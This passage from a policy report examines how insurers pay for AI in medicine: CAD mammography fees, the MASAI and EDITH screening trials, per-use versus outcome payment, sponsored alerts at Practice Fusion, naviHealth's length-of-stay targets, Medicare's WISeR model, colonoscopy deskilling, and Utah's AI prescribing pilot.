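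Radiologists may also have relied too much on the absence of a mark. In an earlier experiment that Lehman's team cites, radiologists were less likely to report some kinds of visible abnormality when the software hadn't marked them. Radiologists who rely on the software this way delegate the search to a system that sometimes misses cancers. But a radiologist who ignored every mark made the same decisions as before while her clinic collected the fee, so the clinic's use of CAD was padded use.

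At first, the main problem was false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports Fenton's finding that CAD reduced overall accuracy. At the seven facilities that adopted it, recalls rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000 women and biopsies from 14.7 to 17.6. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. In Lehman's later data, recalls were no more common with CAD than without, perhaps because radiologists had learned to discount its marks.

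False alarms and uncertain diagnoses cause worry and increase medical spending. The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, reports on a study that linked CAD to about $279 million in Medicare spending over several years: $163 million in fees, $54 million in follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million in treatment for DCIS. Each dollar in fees therefore came with about 70 cents of other spending, though some of that treatment may have helped patients.

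Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost US insurers over $400 million a year in total. Medicare was paying about $7 a mammogram for CAD, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Under the earlier rule, the right payment was zero if CAD prevented no harm. In a commentary that Yee quotes, Fenton called on Congress to end the Medicare payment.

### What happened when the fee ended

In 2017, Medicare stopped paying separately for computer-aided detection (CAD) and included it in the payment for a mammogram, so clinics earned the same amount with or without it. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* calculated that clinics would receive less for a screening mammogram than they previously had for the mammogram and CAD combined.

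The official reason for combining the codes was that clinics now typically used CAD, not that CAD had failed. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), from the publisher of US billing codes, gave this reason and said the combined codes reflected "the current standard of care". If the fee had helped make CAD common, it had also helped make it the standard, regardless of the evidence on its accuracy.

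No one seems to have published a count of how many clinics kept using CAD after 2016. The last count found that 91.4% of facilities with digital machines used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business. The researchers had thought that studies critical of CAD might reduce its use, but they didn't. Medicare's new codes also made later changes harder to track, because a bill for a mammogram no longer shows whether the clinic used CAD.

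Use stayed high even though Medicare's payment had fallen from $19 in 2003 to about $7 by 2015. The original payment may still have mattered, because a clinic deciding whether to buy a system has to recover the whole price. Once it owns one, running it on another mammogram costs almost nothing, so $7 is more than enough to keep it in use, and even no payment might be enough. If clinics did continue after 2017, the fee could still have been the reason they started. A payer that rewards a system too early may therefore be unable to stop clinics from using it by withdrawing the money.

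### Newer AI finds more cancers

Today's software is much better. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's images.

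| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%. These figures aren't comparable with Lehman's, because MASAI followed women for up to two years instead of one, and Swedish radiologists call back far fewer women than American ones.

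The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. This number would rise if the AI missed dangerous tumours, but would stay the same if it only found more harmless abnormalities. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They estimated a 12% decrease, with a margin of error from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI met that standard but may not have reduced interval cancers at all.

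Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have caused trouble later, and finding those early may help, but others might never have caused any. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if interval cancers hadn't fallen at all, because radiologists found more cancers at screening.

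An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the additional cancers found suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. Longer follow-up could show whether the benefit is real.

The rest of the evidence points the same way but is less direct. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results. The European panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised the number of cancers found by 17% and 18%. MASAI's main limits are that it took place in one country with one type of machine and one AI system (Taipei Times, 2026).

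A system can also work better at one clinic than at another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS). Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the AI caught 54.1% and the first radiologist caught 43.7%. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed so much from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. A clinic that skipped this step could provide worse screening and still collect the same fee.

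#### Testing before paying

England is now running a much larger trial, EDITH, before deciding whether to change its screening programme. It should include nearly 700,000 women over three years and has £10 million ($13 million) in funding, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). By Lehman's estimate, US insurers were spending that much on CAD every 12 days.

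*英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026) reports that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram during the UK's trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening, and that the NHS will change its procedures only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice. Testing before changing procedures is nearly the reverse of the order in which the US handled computer-aided detection (CAD).

England and Sweden also have less need to pay clinics for using AI. Both normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so a system that safely replaces some second readings saves labour. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI adds to their costs unless it makes that reading faster. This strengthens the case for a separate fee in the US, but it also increases the risk of paying for software that adds little.

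### The argument over paying per use

Ravi Parikh and Lorens Helmchen argue in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) that if insurers pay each time a clinic uses an AI system, clinics have a reason to use it too often, including on patients who gain little. They prefer payments that reward better outcomes, or that expire unless the system proves useful.

The problem is worse for software than for most medical services. An unnecessary operation takes a surgeon hours, but a clinic can run a program on another image for a few cents. Nearly the whole fee is then profit, so the clinic has almost no reason of its own to limit use.

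Defenders of per-use payment can reply that clinics won't buy even a good system if the benefits go to patients and insurers. They can also distinguish between software that adds to a doctor's work and software that replaces it. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI, without a specialist, checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. If the AI exam replaces a visit to an eye doctor, a fee for it needn't raise total spending. The exam may also reach people who would otherwise have skipped it.

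Paying clinics for outcomes is difficult when bad outcomes are rare. Based on MASAI's estimates, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would expect about nine interval cancers without AI and eight with it. Chance alone would typically move either number up or down by about three in a year. An insurer therefore couldn't fairly reward one clinic for having eight cases instead of nine, though it could judge a system on results from hundreds of thousands of women.

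MASAI also shows that the right fee would be uncertain even with a very good trial. If preventing one interval cancer were worth $100,000 to patients and insurers, the trial's estimate of 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women would justify paying clinics $21 per mammogram. But The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a margin of error from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer, so the right fee could be anything from charging clinics $28 to paying them $70. This calculation leaves out the savings on reading time, the value of finding slower cancers early, and the harm of treating women who didn't need it.

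Using a system doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a trial of written cases that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently relied on it too little, at least on written cases, and paying them to open the program wouldn't have corrected that.

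#### What insurers and patients pay now

US payment rules differ between types of software. Medicare has had a billing code for the automated eye exam since 2021, so clinics can charge for each one. Clinics receive no extra payment for using traditional CAD. Insurers were not yet paying for newer AI in mammography at the end of 2024, according to Applied Radiology's *Women Will Pay for AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening* (2024).

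AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of the 215 Society of Breast Imaging members who answered a survey had introduced AI for detecting breast cancer. Respondents may be unusually interested in AI, but the result suggests that clinics don't always need an insurer's fee to adopt it.

Some clinics charge patients instead. The imaging company RadNet first offered women an AI review of their mammograms for $60 and later cut the price to $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. RadNet estimated that about 40% of women accepted.

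Women at ten practices who paid for such a programme were 21% more likely to have a cancer detected. This difference doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because women who worry about their risk, perhaps with good reason, may be more willing to pay, and in some cases the programme also included a review by a second radiologist. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) acknowledges in a summary that the AI's effectiveness is hard to separate from differences in who enrols.

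When the patient pays, the person who bears the risk at least decides whether the software is worth $40. But she usually knows less about its accuracy than the clinic, which earns money each time she agrees to pay. Her choice is therefore weaker evidence of the software's value than a customer's choice of a product she can judge for herself.

### Rewards for following software

Clinics received the CAD fee for running the program, whatever the radiologist then decided. Other arrangements use money or pressure to favor a particular answer, which is more dangerous because it can change what the software recommends or penalize people who overrule it.

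#### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

Practice Fusion sold software that doctors use to keep patients' records. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, the US Department of Justice announced. The company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for alerts in the software meant to increase prescriptions of the opioid maker's drugs. The settlement also covered civil allegations, never tested in court, about alerts that other drug companies had sponsored.

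The company that wrote the alerts was paid, but the doctors weren't paid to follow them, so a doctor could have no financial interest in the decision and still receive biased advice. The sponsorship made the system less accurate, and the people who relied on it weren't told. A doctor who had learned to trust the software's ordinary reminders, such as those about vaccinations, had no easy way to know that a sponsored alert was different.

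The settlement establishes that the company sold influence over its alerts, but not how many patients received opioids because of them, since some would have got the same prescription anyway.

#### An algorithm's predicted length of stay

The allegations against the insurer UnitedHealth concern pressure on staff rather than payments to a software company. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, which is about four hours for stays that average 17 days.

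If that account is accurate, an employee who saw that a patient needed another week had to choose between extending the stay and meeting her target. The target would also make the algorithm look accurate, because staff would end patients' stays close to the dates it predicted.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, claiming that it used the algorithm to refuse care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims and let the contract claims continue, without deciding whether they are true.

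The lawsuit claims that the algorithm is wrong 90% of the time. That figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the true error rate could be much lower and still be high enough to matter.

#### Medicare's share of savings

Medicare has begun to pay contractors a share of the money they save it by averting unnecessary care. Its WISeR model (short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. Under the model, contractors use AI and other tools to review whether procedures such as nerve stimulator implants and some knee operations are necessary.

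This arrangement pays the company for lowering spending, not for using AI or improving health. Suppose the company keeps 10% of the savings on a $5,000 procedure. It earns $500 if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves it. Even if it thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will overturn the refusal and cancel its payment, it expects to earn $350 by refusing. To remove that incentive, Medicare would have to cancel the payment and also charge the company about $1,170 for each refusal reversed by Medicare or on appeal.

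WISeR includes some protection against this. A qualified clinician must confirm each refusal, doctors can resubmit requests, and Medicare adjusts payments for the quality of a company's reviews. Whether that is enough depends on how often Medicare detects wrongful refusals. The reversal rate leaves out patients who give up after a wrongful refusal, though they might be the ones harmed most. Medicare could find such cases by asking independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

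### What happens when the AI is switched off

Paying clinics to use decision support more could also affect how well doctors work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI clearly helps doctors find them. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

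A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. One explanation is that doctors had come to depend on the AI to draw their attention to adenomas, and searched less well by themselves.

The study compared two periods and didn't assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain any decline. Nobody paid these doctors a bonus for using AI, so the results can't show whether a fee would have made any decline worse. Sánchez treats the results as a signal that needs further testing.

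Even if the whole decline was real, AI could still help patients overall. Suppose it raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group would be worse off only if doctors used AI in fewer than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the trials and the Polish study involved different doctors, but it suggests that the risk to patients is greatest when doctors use AI only occasionally or when the system breaks down. A clinic could check for a decline by having doctors perform a random sample of colonoscopies without AI and tracking how many adenomas they find.

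### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing an AI from the company Nolla Health that has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review. Until then, a doctor had to make that decision. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

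| Patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Decisions, after the fact |
| After 500 | A weekly sample |

This loosens supervision gradually, which CAD's fee never did, but the numbers of patients are small for judging safety. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin but not for a drug that can damage the liver.

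The stages of supervision also depend on how many patients the AI has treated, so a company that earns money from each prescription could reach lighter supervision just by growing quickly. A safer rule would reduce supervision only when the error rate was low enough, and restore it if the rate rose or the company changed its model. The weekly sample will be most useful if an independent doctor draws it at random and contacts some patients to find out whether the treatment worked.
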